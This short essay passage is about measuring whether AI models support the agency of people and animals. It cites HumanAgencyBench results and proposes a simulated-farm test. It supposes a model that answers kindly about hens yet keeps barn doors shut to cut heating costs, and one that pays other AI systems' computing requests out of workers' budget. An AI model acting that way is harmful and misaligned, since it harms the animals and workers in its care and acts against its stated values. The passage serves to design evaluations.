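All of these tests measure models' answers. An AI could give thoughtful answers about hens and still keep every door shut to lower the heating bill when running a barn.

No deployed system is known to maximise anyone's empowerment, human or animal. The coding assistant trained to leave choices to programmers was a research project, and Anthropic asks Claude to support people's empowerment as one aim among many. The models tested in 2025 on HumanAgencyBench, the set of tests in which an assistant should help a student think, showed only low to moderate support for human agency, though Anthropic's did best overall.

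A more direct test would give a current model control of a simulated farm with hens, workers who want time off, a budget and doors it can open. Researchers could measure how many options the hens and the workers have before and after the model acts, then repeat the test with instructions to empower only the workers, both groups, or both without leaving any worker worse off. They could also add AI systems that request more computing power, to see whether the model pays for it from the workers' budget.
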